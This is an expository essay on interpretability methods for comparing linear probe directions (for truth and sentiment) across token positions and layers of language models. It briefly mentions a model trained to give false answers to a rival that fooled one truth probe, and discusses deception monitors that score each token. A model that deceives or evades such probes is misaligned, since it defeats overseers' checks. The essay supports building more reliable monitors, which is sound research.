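# Comparing Linear Feature Directions Across Token Positions and Layers in Transformers

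## The question and the terms it needs

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to test whether they encode some property of the input. In work on language models, the property is often the truth of a statement or the sentiment of a review. Training the probe yields a direction in the space of activations, along which examples with the property separate from those without it. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, produces a separate activation for every word of its input after every layer. Researchers can therefore train the same kind of probe in hundreds of places, and each place gives its own direction. Some of these directions nearly coincide and others are close to perpendicular. It is harder to work out what either result implies about the model.

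### One sentence and its grid of directions

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used sentences like "The city of Paris is in France." to study how language models represent factual truth. A language model first splits the sentence into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. If each word is one token and the full stop is another, this sentence has eight tokens, and "France" is at token position 7. The model then passes all eight positions through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model probed in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers.

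At each position the model keeps a running vector of 4,096 numbers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed vector the model has learned for that token, and each layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. For example, the residual stream at "France" after layer 10 is the embedding of "France" plus the outputs of the first ten layers at that position. A site is one combination of token position and layer, so the sentence has 8 × 32 = 256 sites.

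Most of these activations cannot hold the truth value of the sentence. In a model that generates text from left to right, the activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. "The city of Paris is in" can begin a true sentence ending in "France" or a false one ending in "Japan", and its activations are the same in both. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, use Riga and Latvia to make the same point that the words before the country's name have no truth value and so cannot carry a signal of it. That leaves the activations at "France" and the full stop. Each token has activations at 32 layers, which gives 64 candidate truth directions and 2,016 pairs to compare.

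### Probes, directions and two comparisons

A linear probe multiplies each number in an activation by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Poulis and colleagues fit one probe per layer with the formula

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In this formula, h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training statements, w is the weight vector, and σ turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts w until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false statements get probabilities near 0. The trained w is the truth direction at that layer.

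Another common method, which needs no training loop, subtracts the mean activation of the false statements from the mean activation of the true ones. The result is called the mean-difference direction. For example, if a model had only two numbers per activation, and the activations averaged (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones, the mean-difference direction would be (2, 0). Vectors that differ only in length have the same direction, so (2, 0) and (5, 0) are the same direction, while (−2, 0) is the opposite one.

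The cosine similarity of two directions u and v is (u · v) / (|u| |v|), their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for (2, 0) and (5, 0), which point the same way; 0 for (2, 0) and (0, 3), which are perpendicular; and −1 for (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which point in opposite directions. For (2, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, it is about 0.71.

The other comparison uses a probe's performance, usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one. If three true statements score 4, 3 and 1, and two false ones score 2 and 0, the true statement scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, while a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the statements almost perfectly in the wrong order. Flipping the sign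 of the score changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, reports that a truth probe had an AUROC of 0.006 on a model that had learned to give false answers to a rival, although a probe with more varied training data ranked the same activations without error.

Probe transfer means testing a probe, without refitting it, at a site other than its training site. For example, one could fit a probe at the full stop after layer 15 and use it to score the activations at "France" after layer 15, or at the full stop after layer 25. This is possible because the activation vectors at every site in the model have the same number of dimensions. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, compared probes across the layers of one model using both cosine similarity and transfer. They explain that cosine similarity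 measures whether two weight vectors point the same way, while transfer tests whether they give the same predictions on new data.

"Transfer" can also mean applying a probe to a different dataset at the same site, as Marks and Tegmark do, or to a different language model, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) do in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. Neither result settles what happens when a probe is applied at a different site in the same model.

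A map of probe AUROCs across layers and token positions also doesn't show whether a feature keeps the same direction. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect wrong answers at every layer and at each token from the end of the question to the end of the response. The probes worked best at the words that give the answer, such as "Hartford" in a response about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the AUROC was 0.85 at the last of these words and 0.71 at the last token of the response. But each combination of layer and token has a separately trained probe, so two neighbouring probes could both reach 0.85 with perpendicular weights.

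### What "one representation" can mean

Suppose a probe at "France" and a probe at the full stop both separate true statements from false ones. We might naturally say that the model has one representation of truth at both positions. This can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

The most literal meaning is that the same vector marks truth at both sites, so the cosine is close to 1. Gilg and colleagues make a similar claim about preferences in Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google. They describe a single axis that stays stable across most of the network. Their probes from layers 29 to 59 have cosines of at least 0.5 with one another, and at least 0.8 between adjacent layers. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and the probes from layers 2 to 17 are nearly perpendicular to the late ones, so "single axis" seems accurate only if sameness means something looser.

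It might mean that both vectors lie in the same subspace, a part of the activation space with far fewer dimensions. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), for example, are perpendicular but lie in the same plane. *Talking Heads*, an analysis of two language models, describes subspaces that act as channels between layers. Earlier layers write a feature into a few dimensions of the residual stream (three in one GPT-2 case), and later layers read it from those dimensions. Any two vectors share a plane, so a claim of this kind has to limit the size of the subspace. It would be informative if all 64 truth directions fit into three dimensions out of 4,096.

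The two vectors may also be related by a fixed linear map, a single matrix that takes the truth direction at "France" to the one at the full stop for every input. For example, rotating a vector by 90 degrees in a plane brings its cosine with the original down to 0 but loses no information. Similarly, in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), a small model had two separately tokenised copies of English, and the embeddings of matching tokens had a cosine of only 0.012. One fitted linear map raised this to 0.560 on tokens not used in the fit.

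Such a map must be fitted without using the truth directions themselves, because some matrix will take any given vector to any other. Sadeghi and Becker fit their maps between models on neutral, unlabeled text. A probe transferred through these maps achieves 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe.

The remaining meaning concerns use. The vectors differ, but later components of the model respond to them in the same way. For example, a component that adds two coordinates gives 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). An attention head, the part of a layer that moves information from one token position to another, applies the same matrices at every position, and Elhage and colleagues note that it often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a head that takes in 128 of them copies the same thing from two activations that differ only along the other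 3,968 (ignoring the rescaling before each layer). Identical vectors can also have different effects. The weights that determine which positions a head draws on are separate from the weights that determine what it copies, so a head may draw on the full stop and hardly at all on "France".

An alternative to all four meanings is that the two probes detect different properties that happen to agree on the training labels. Marks and Tegmark suggest a good candidate for such a property, which they call close association. Beijing is closely associated with China, and Paris with France, regardless of what a sentence says about them.

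| Statement | True? | City and country closely associated? |
|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | yes | yes |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | no | no |
| The city of Paris is not in France. | no | yes |
| The city of Paris is not in Japan. | yes | no |

If the training set contains only statements like those in the top two rows, the two columns of labels are identical and training cannot distinguish the properties. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The probe at "France" might then track association while the probe at the full stop tracks truth, and both would reach an AUROC near 1. Real datasets come close to this. Marks and Tegmark compared the truth of their city statements with the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. The correlation was 0.85 for affirmative statements and −0.63 for statements with "not", so true text and probable text are hard to tell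 apart in an affirmative training set. Two probes with a cosine of 0.95 may both be tracking association, so agreement between probes does not rule out the problem.

### Why the site matters in practice

Researchers often fix the site before they look for a direction. For LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark used activations at the statement's final full stop after layer 15. They chose this site because of an experiment in which they replaced single activations in a prompt about a false statement with activations from a prompt about a true one. The statement's last word and its full stop were among the sites where the replacement shifted the model's true-or-false answer. They also report that other middle layers gave similar patterns, but that the last word, one token before the full stop, sometimes did not. There the main axes of variation could follow the word itself, with statements that end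 in "China" clustering together whether they were true or false.

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, similarly concluded that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of tasks. They fitted their directions at every layer, but only at the adjectives in short template film reviews, and kept the verbs for testing. However, they found that sentiment information also accumulates at commas and full stops.

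Poulis and colleagues object to single-layer studies because, in their data, different tasks separate best at different layers, and because a direction from an early layer may reflect a surface feature of the sentence. Their own probes cover all the layers but only the final token, so they would miss half of the 64 sites in the Paris example. Gilg and colleagues are more careful than most about claiming uniqueness. They claim that a direction predicts and steers preferences, but deny that it is the only one. When they removed it from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe predicted preferences on familiar topics almost as well, though it failed on new topics.

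A probe trained at one token position can also be applied at others. Gilg and colleagues fitted theirs at the token that closes the user's message, then added its direction to the tokens of one task description and subtracted it from those of another. As they raised the strength from its most negative to its most positive setting, the chance that Gemma-3-27B chose the first task rose from about 1% to about 99%, so the direction evidently had an effect away from the position where they had found it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad had less success. Their probes, trained on the last token, classified "the", "city" and "of" with high confidence, although nothing is true or false yet at those tokens. Sadeghi and Becker compared a score at the last token with the highest score over all the tokens of a text. The last-token score separated the labels better for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three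 of their models.

These differences would matter for a deception monitor that scores every token as a model writes it. If the same vector marks the property at every position, the monitor can use one set of weights. If a linear map relates the positions, the monitor also needs that map and may fail without it, even though the information is still present. If the vectors share only how the model later uses them, weights from one site can be useless at another. If the probes detect different properties, high scores at "France" and at the full stop are evidence of different things, and refitting the probe on the same labels will not help.

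## How a transformer keeps or changes a direction

Whether a truth direction from layer 10 still works at layer 20 depends on what the ten layers in between add to the activations. Whether it works at another token depends on how attention copies information between positions. Either process can make the cosine similarity between the two directions low even when the model has lost no information about truth.

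### The residual update

Every layer has two parts. Attention adds information from the current and earlier positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. For one position, the update is

h′ = h + a + m,

where h is the old vector, a is attention's output, m is the MLP's output and h′ is the new vector.

To find out what this does to the truth direction, average the equation over the true statements and again over the false ones, then subtract. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

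d′ = d + Δa + Δm.

Here d is the old class difference (the mean-difference direction with its length kept), and Δa and Δm are the corresponding differences for the outputs of attention and the MLP. The equation is exact even though attention and MLPs are nonlinear, because it uses only their outputs. It does not apply to the weights of a trained probe, which also depend on how the activations vary within each class.

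Anything a layer adds equally to both classes cancels out of the difference between them. For example, adding (100, 0) to every activation moves them all a long way but leaves that difference unchanged.

### Addition and replacement

Suppose the class difference is (3, 0, 0), and the next layer adds a perpendicular difference of (0, 4, 0). The new class difference is (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and its cosine with the old one is 3/5 = 0.6. But the classes are still 3 apart along the old direction, because the layer added nothing along it.

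If a further layer adds (0, 0, 12), the class difference becomes (3, 4, 12), with a length of 13. Its cosine with the original is 3/13, or about 0.23, an angle of 77 degrees. The original direction still separates the classes by 3. When every addition is perpendicular to what came before, the cosines of successive steps multiply (0.6 × 5/13 = 3/13), so moderate changes at each layer produce a low cosine after several layers.

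In true replacement, by contrast, a layer cancels the old component. The table shows four things a layer could do to a class difference of (3, 0).

| Layer adds | New class difference | Cosine with the old one | Separation along the old direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 4) | (3, 4) | 0.6 | 3 |
| (−1.5, 2) | (1.5, 2) | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| (−3, 4) | (0, 4) | 0 | 0 |
| (−6, 0) | (−3, 0) | −1 | −3 |

A cosine of 0.6 can therefore mean that the old signal is intact or that half of it is gone, depending on the new length. The separation along the old direction equals the new length times the cosine, so it is still 3 if the new length is 5 (5 × 0.6) but falls to 1.5 if the new length is 2.5 (2.5 × 0.6).

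An old probe may work less well at later layers even if the separation between the class means is intact, because those layers may add variation along the old direction that is unrelated to truth. For example, if the mean scores stay 3 apart while the standard deviation within each class grows from 1 to 6, the separation falls from three standard deviations to half of one.

There is some evidence that transformers both keep and change directions. According to Elhage and colleagues, information stays in the residual stream unless a layer actively deletes it. They expect space in the stream to be in high demand because an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. They also found some neurons whose output weights point nearly opposite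 to their input weights. These neurons could free up space by cancelling the component that activates them, but Elhage and colleagues present this only as a possibility, and the neurons may delete information only in some contexts.

He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, tested how much models depend on perpendicular additions. They split each update into a part parallel to the incoming activation, which only rescales it, and a part perpendicular to it, which turns it. Removing the perpendicular part at every layer of Qwen3-1.7B raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by tens of thousands for attention and by millions for the MLPs. Changing the size of the parallel part over a wide range did much less damage.

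So the model needs the additions that turn its activations. But He and colleagues measured angles from the whole activation, and an update perpendicular to the activation can still lie along the class difference. For example, if the activation is (10, 0) and the class difference is (0, 1), an update of (0, 1) turns the activation but leaves the truth direction unchanged. We therefore can't infer from their results how often a truth direction turns.

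### Copies at other positions

The full stop in "The city of Paris is in France." has the same embedding as the full stop in "The city of Paris is in Japan." The class difference at that token is therefore zero before the first layer. Any truth signal there must come from attention, or from later processing of what attention brought in.

An attention head produces this signal in two steps. The value matrix W_V compresses the activation at "France" into a shorter vector, and the output matrix W_O expands the result and adds it at the full stop. If the head gives "France" an attention weight of 0.5 in both true and false statements, a class difference of d at "France" adds a difference of 0.5 · W_O W_V d at the full stop, ignoring normalisation.

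The copy's direction depends on the product W_O W_V. Suppose d is (3, 0). If the product leaves vectors unchanged, the copy is (1.5, 0) and has a cosine of 1 with the original. If it turns vectors by 90 degrees, the copy is (0, 1.5) and the cosine is 0. A probe can still separate the classes equally well at either position. The copy keeps its direction only if W_O W_V maps d to a positive multiple of itself, or nearly so. If the matrices sent d in a random direction, the cosine in a 4,096-dimensional model would typically be about 1/√4096, or 0.016.

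The attention weights may also differ between the classes. If a head at the full stop gives the last word a weight of 0.6 in true statements and 0.2 in false ones, it copies more of everything from that word when the statement is true. This creates a class difference at the full stop even along directions that had none at the last word.

Still, one reason to expect a common format across positions is that each layer applies the same weights at every position. Consider an MLP neuron with input weights (1, 0). It detects truth at both "France" and the full stop if truth is (3, 0) at both, but misses it at the full stop if truth is (0, 3) there. Weights of (1, 1) would work for both formats, but they would also pick up any unrelated property along either axis. Training should therefore favour a single direction if the same component has to use truth at both positions.

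This argument applies only if some component uses both positions. A model that reads the truth of a statement only from its full stop can use a different format at "France". The argument also doesn't cover different layers, because they have different weights.

A model can benefit from keeping the formats separate, because values stored along the same direction can cancel out. Elhage and colleagues suggest that models often reserve subspaces of the residual stream for information about other tokens. In the review "The acting was great, the ending awful", a model at "awful" may need both that word's sentiment and the sentiment of the first clause. If it stored both along one direction, +3 for "great" and −3 for "awful" would add up to 0. Storing them in two different directions would preserve both values. Tigges and colleagues found that sentiment information accumulates at commas, which could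 hold a clause's sentiment in either format.

### Normalisation and the shared coordinate system

Attention and the MLP each take a normalised copy of the residual stream as input. Llama models use RMSNorm, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates, √((h₁² + … + hₙ²)/n), and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. One can fold these scales into the weights of the next component, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

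Dividing a vector by a positive number does not change its direction, but it can change how strongly an earlier signal affects the next component's input. If additions to the stream double the length of the activations, a class difference of 3 has half its former effect on that input after normalisation. A probe on the unnormalised stream would still find the full 3. If the classes differ only in length, for example (2, 0) for true statements and (1, 0) for false ones, RMSNorm makes them identical, so such a probe could detect a difference that the next component cannot.

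Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates and so removes any component along (1, 1, …, 1). A truth direction could include such a component and score well, even though no attention or MLP layer would receive it.

We can only compare directions across layers if the layers use the same coordinates. Those coordinates are arbitrary in principle. Elhage and colleagues point out that a model's outputs stay the same if one rotates the whole residual stream and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, so they say the stream has no privileged basis. RMSNorm allows this because rotating a vector doesn't change its length, and *SliceGPT* (2024) uses the same fact to compress models. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) applied such a rotation to a 200-million-parameter model with RMSNorm,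 and the loss changed by far less than it differs between training runs.

Such a rotation also leaves every cosine unchanged, because (Qu) · (Qv) = u · v for any rotation Q. Therefore, the cosine between a direction at layer 10 and one at layer 20 doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of axes.

The layers of a transformer share the same coordinates because h′ = h + a + m adds the old vector directly to the new outputs. If each layer could have its own rotation, a comparison of directions across layers would depend on the rotations chosen. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows that different rotations at successive layers would require an extra matrix on the path that carries the old vector forward, which an ordinary transformer does not have. No such addition connects separately trained models, so their coordinates can differ. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On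 Purpose*, compared two models that differed only in their random seeds. Their internal concept directions were about 90 degrees apart, like those of unrelated models, even after he aligned the directions they use for output.

Layers that share a coordinate system can still use different directions for truth. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah also trained a model in which every read from the residual stream and every write to it went through a different fixed random rotation, and it performed essentially as well as the normal model. A layer's weights can adapt to whatever format they receive and write their output in another.

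In practice, the axes are not entirely arbitrary either. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20–60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes had extremely large values. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts the size of each weight's update separately. The follow-up post *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reports that the effect disappeared when a small language model was trained with plain gradient descent instead. These coordinates affect comparisons of directions if the classes differ along them. For example, the vectors (20, 1, 0) and (20, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.998 even though they agree in only one coordinate.

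### Rotation between layers

Several papers from 2026 report that concept directions rotate as activations pass through a model. The largest survey, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), covers 17 concepts, including sentiment, negation and deception, in 29 models. Henry computed a mean-difference direction at the final token for every layer, divided each model's depth into segments around the layers where a concept's classes separated best, and compared the directions at the start and end of each segment. Their average cosine was 0.285.

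Henry argues that this is too low to be due to noise. When he split the data in half and computed a direction from each half at the same layer, the two directions had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven of the models. But he measured this at the layers with the best separation, and he acknowledges that directions at the start of a segment are noisier. The result also depends on where the segments begin and end, since longer segments tend to have lower cosines. Because he used the absolute values of the cosines, a reversal from (3, 0) to (−3, 0) would count as no rotation.

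I think noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The bigger problem is that we would also expect a cosine of 0.285 from addition. In the example above, the cosine fell to 0.23 while the original direction still separated the classes by 3. Henry notes that he computed each layer's direction independently, so "rotation" describes the difference between those directions rather than a motion he observed. He did not measure whether a direction persists to the final layer.

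The cosine declines even faster for risk-taking directions. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the cosine between versions of the same steering direction fell from about 0.5 at two layers apart to near chance at eight, though it stayed at 0.4–0.5 over 14–16 layers for one way of constructing the direction. Repeatedly adding perpendicular components would give a similar decline, since a cosine of 0.5 at each of four two-layer steps multiplies to about 0.06.

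Oskin provides better evidence for rotation, because he tested whether many concept directions move together. He fitted a single rotation to ordinary token activations at neighbouring layers, without using the concepts, and then applied it to the concept directions. The rotation predicted their positions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.76 when assuming they don't move. The average turn was about 29 degrees per layer. The models were small, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters, and the averages cover the five of nine training runs that produced a usable model.

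A layer can produce this turn by addition. Suppose it adds (0, 0.55) to a feature at (1, 0), and (−0.55, 0) to another feature at (0, 1). The results are (1, 0.55) and (−0.55, 1). Both features turn by 29 degrees and become slightly longer, and the angle between them is still 90 degrees. Projecting onto the old direction (1, 0) separates the first feature's classes as well as before, but the projection now also depends on the second feature, which can make an old probe less accurate.

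Oskin found no such simple motion in the last few layers, where the model forms its prediction. The best rotation explained only 38% of the change in whole activations, and their length grew by a factor of 1.74, which a pure rotation cannot cause. He concludes that these layers add the answer rather than rotate earlier content into place. Late directions may therefore differ from earlier ones because they include new components for the next word.

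Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied how each layer of three larger models responds to small changes in its input. In Llama 3.1 8B, the input directions that early layers amplify most come out pointing in almost entirely different directions, while late layers preserve the directions they amplify most much better. The late attention and MLP blocks still don't come close to preserving direction on their own, but the layer adds their outputs to its unchanged input, which makes up more of the sum than in early layers. This suggests that directions should change less from one late layer to the next, at least for the most amplified inputs.

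The paper also describes these layers as rotational because about 98% of the eigenvalues of their response matrices come in complex pairs, which indicates rotation within a plane. This is weak evidence of anything the model has learned, since a matrix of random numbers of the same size would have about 99%.

Fernando and Guitchounts also estimate that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive from the first layer to the last. Their measure weights each direction by the square of its amplification, so the low count doesn't show that the other directions are lost. If a few directions grow a thousandfold, a truth direction that keeps its original size adds almost nothing to the count, even if it reaches the last layer intact.

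## How a direction is fitted and how a cosine is read

Gilg and colleagues compared the weights of trained probes, while Henry compared differences between class means. On the same activations, one method can give a cosine of 1 between two sites while the other gives a cosine near 0. Even with a single method, the cosine depends on the number of examples and how many dimensions the activations actually occupy.

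### Three fitting methods

The mean-difference direction is

d = μ₊ − μ₋,

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations of the true and false statements.

Logistic regression is the trained probe from the first section, which turns a score w · (h − μ) into a probability p. Training looks for the weights w that minimise the average of

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. A true statement adds 0.11 to the total if the probe gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives it 0.1.

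Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) has an explicit formula:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates after subtracting each statement's class mean, and its other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each coordinate of the class difference by that coordinate's variance. For example, a class difference of (2, 2) with variances of 1 and 4 gives weights of (2, 0.5), so the probe relies mostly on the less noisy coordinate.

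Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction as LDA if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ and there is unlimited data. They also show that LDA is equivalent to taking the difference between the class means after whitening, which multiplies every activation by Σ^(−1/2) so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1.

Researchers disagree about which method to use. Marks and Tegmark favour the mean difference and add the Σ⁻¹ correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried all three methods on Llama-3.3-70B and chose logistic regression based on how well the probes worked across different kinds of truth.

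### Weights and patterns

A classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the class difference because they also cancel noise. Marks and Tegmark explain this with a second feature that varies independently of truth but whose direction is not perpendicular to the truth direction.

Suppose truth shifts activations along (1, 0), and the length of the country's name shifts them along (1, 1). If name length has a variance of 2 and each coordinate has independent noise with a variance of 1, the covariance matrix has 3s on its diagonal and 2s elsewhere. The LDA weights are then proportional to (3, −2). With those weights, a unit of truth changes the score by 3, and a unit of name length changes it by 1. With the mean-difference direction (1, 0), each changes the score by 1.

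The negative second weight therefore subtracts name length and does not represent truth. As the variance of name length grows, the weights approach (1, −1), a direction that cancels name length completely but is 45 degrees from the truth direction. Marks and Tegmark make their argument for data that a linear boundary can separate perfectly. On such data, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and this boundary tilts for the same reason.

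Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes extraction filters from activation patterns. A filter is the set of weights that recovers a signal from the data, while a pattern gives the strength and sign of the signal in each channel. In the paper's simplest example, the first channel records the signal plus a heartbeat and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second channel from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the filter is (1, −1), but the pattern is (1, 0).

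A channel with no signal can even get the largest weight. In another of their examples, the class means are (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so the second channel has the same mean in both classes. The within-class variances are 1.02 for the first channel and 0.15 for the second, and the covariance is −0.30. The LDA weights are then proportional to (1, 2). The weighted sum has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone.

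Haufe and colleagues also give a formula for turning the weights of a single probe back into a pattern:

a ∝ Σₓ w,

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes together. Each entry of a is then proportional to the covariance between one channel and the probe's score. In the last example, the formula turns (1, 2) back into (1, 0). For LDA weights, it always returns the mean-difference direction, because Σₓ differs from the within-class covariance only by a multiple of d dᵀ, which sends every vector to a multiple of d.

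The distinction matters for interventions. If (1, 0) is the pattern, adding it to an activation imitates the change from false to true, whereas adding (1, −1) also changes the second coordinate, which does not differ between true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark fitted directions to city statements and added them to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false statements about Spanish vocabulary. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model treats false statements as true as confidently as it does true ones, the mean-difference direction scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13. But in the 70B model the scores were 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression did better at making true statements seem false. So the mean difference is not always the better direction for interventions, though it did better in most of their tests.

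### The same class difference at two sites

Noise correlations can make two sites look different even if truth has the same effect at both. Suppose the class difference is (1, 0) at sites A and B, each coordinate has a within-class variance of 1, and the correlation between the coordinates is 0.9 at A and −0.9 at B.

| | Site A | Site B | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise correlation | 0.9 | −0.9 | |
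| Mean-difference direction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| LDA weights, up to length | (1, −0.9) | (1, 0.9) | 0.10 |
| Pattern recovered from the weights | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |

At site A, the second coordinate tends to be high when noise has pushed the first one up, so the probe subtracts it. At site B, it tends to be low in that case, so the probe adds it. The cosine between the two weight vectors is (1 − 0.81)/(1 + 0.81), or about 0.10. Both probes work well at their own sites, where they separate the class means by 2.3 standard deviations, compared with 1 for the mean-difference direction.

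The mean-difference cosine is not always the one to trust. Suppose the noise is the same as before, but the class difference is (1, 0.9) at site A and (1, −0.9) at site B. The mean differences then have a cosine of 0.10, while the LDA weights are proportional to (1, 0) at both sites. The second coordinate gives the probe no further information because its class difference is exactly what its correlation with the first would predict. Truth therefore affects the activations differently at the two sites, but the best way to read it from them is the same.

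The weights also depend on a constant, λ, that papers often treat as a technical detail. A covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has no inverse when it is estimated from 1,000 statements, and a common remedy is to add λ to every diagonal entry. In the first two-site example, the same activations give weights with a cosine of 0.10 when λ = 0, 0.66 when λ = 1 and 0.98 when λ = 9. As λ grows, the weights approach the mean-difference direction.

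Logistic regression behaves similarly under a strong penalty on large weights, if the two classes are the same size. Two papers may therefore report different "probe cosines" because they used different penalties. A comparison across sites is easier to interpret if it gives the cosine of the mean differences, the cosine of the weights and the penalty strength.

### The chance baseline

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* derives. If we rotate the axes so that the first direction is (1, 0, …, 0), the cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction. The squares of that direction's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d.

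For d = 4,096, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.15 would be more than nine standard deviations from 0. But activations don't vary equally in all dimensions. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data have fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. If two directions lie in the same 100 dimensions, chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.15 is only 1.5 standard deviations from 0.

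The participation ratio is one measure of effective dimension. It is the square of the sum of the variances along the principal axes, divided by the sum of the squared variances. Two axes with variances of 1 and 1 give 2²/2 = 2. Variances of 100 and 1 give 101²/10,001, or about 1.02, because nearly all the variation is along one axis. The ratio suits mean differences, whose random errors are largest where the activations vary most. It is less suitable for LDA weights, because Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to the axes with little variation.

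Shuffling the labels is a safer way to measure the baseline. This means assigning "true" and "false" to the sentences at random, fitting a direction at each site, computing the cosine, and repeating this many times. Each sentence should keep the same random label at both sites. The resulting cosines may centre well above 0 for neighbouring layers, because an accidental difference between two groups of sentences mostly carries over from one layer to the next. If random labels give a cosine of 0.9 between layers 14 and 15, a cosine of 0.9 for truth is not evidence of anything specific to truth.

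### The noise ceiling

At the other end of the scale, two estimates of the same direction rarely have a cosine of 1. Each estimated class difference is the real one plus an error from the choice of sentences:

d̂ = d + e.

If two estimates have independent errors, the errors cancel out on average in the dot product, which leaves |d|². They do not cancel in the length of each estimate, whose expected square is |d|² + E|e|². The expected cosine is therefore approximately

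|d|² / (|d|² + E|e|²).

The noise ceiling depends on e, the error in the difference between the two class means. Let T be the within-class variance summed over all coordinates. A mean of n examples has an expected squared error of T/n. The difference uses two such means, so E|e|² = 2T/n.

Suppose |d|² = 4 and T = 400. With 100 examples per class, the expected squared error is 800/100 = 8 and the ceiling is 4/(4 + 8), or about 0.33. A researcher who compared two sites with identical truth directions could get a cosine of 0.33 and wrongly conclude that the direction had rotated by 71 degrees. With 1,000 examples per class, the error falls to 0.8 and the ceiling rises to 0.83.

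Real studies don't know |d|² in advance, but they can estimate the ceiling by splitting the data. They fit one direction to each half and compute the cosine between the two. This value is too low, because each half has only half the examples and so twice the expected squared error. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

r = 2r½ / (1 + r½),

where r½ is the cosine between the halves and r is the ceiling for the full sample. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the same correction for repeated brain recordings, and averages the result over many random splits.

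| Examples per class | Expected squared error | Split-half cosine | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| 3,800 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

*Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (2026) derives the expected split-half cosine for directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts. If the noise has the same variance σ² in all d dimensions, this cosine is 1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = n|d|²/(dσ²). The formula matched simulations to within 0.0015. In the example above, dσ² is 400, so κ is 1 at 100 examples per class and the split-half cosine is 1/5, as in the table. If the number of dimensions doubles while the signal |d|² and the noise per dimension σ² stay the same, getting the same cosine requires twice as many examples.

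One can also estimate the ceiling without splitting the data. The brain-recording paper estimates the signal variance by subtracting the estimated noise variance from the total variance. For class differences, the analogous step is to subtract 2T/n from the squared length of the estimate. With 100 examples per class, the squared length averages 12. Subtracting 8 leaves a signal of 4, and 4/12 again gives 0.33.

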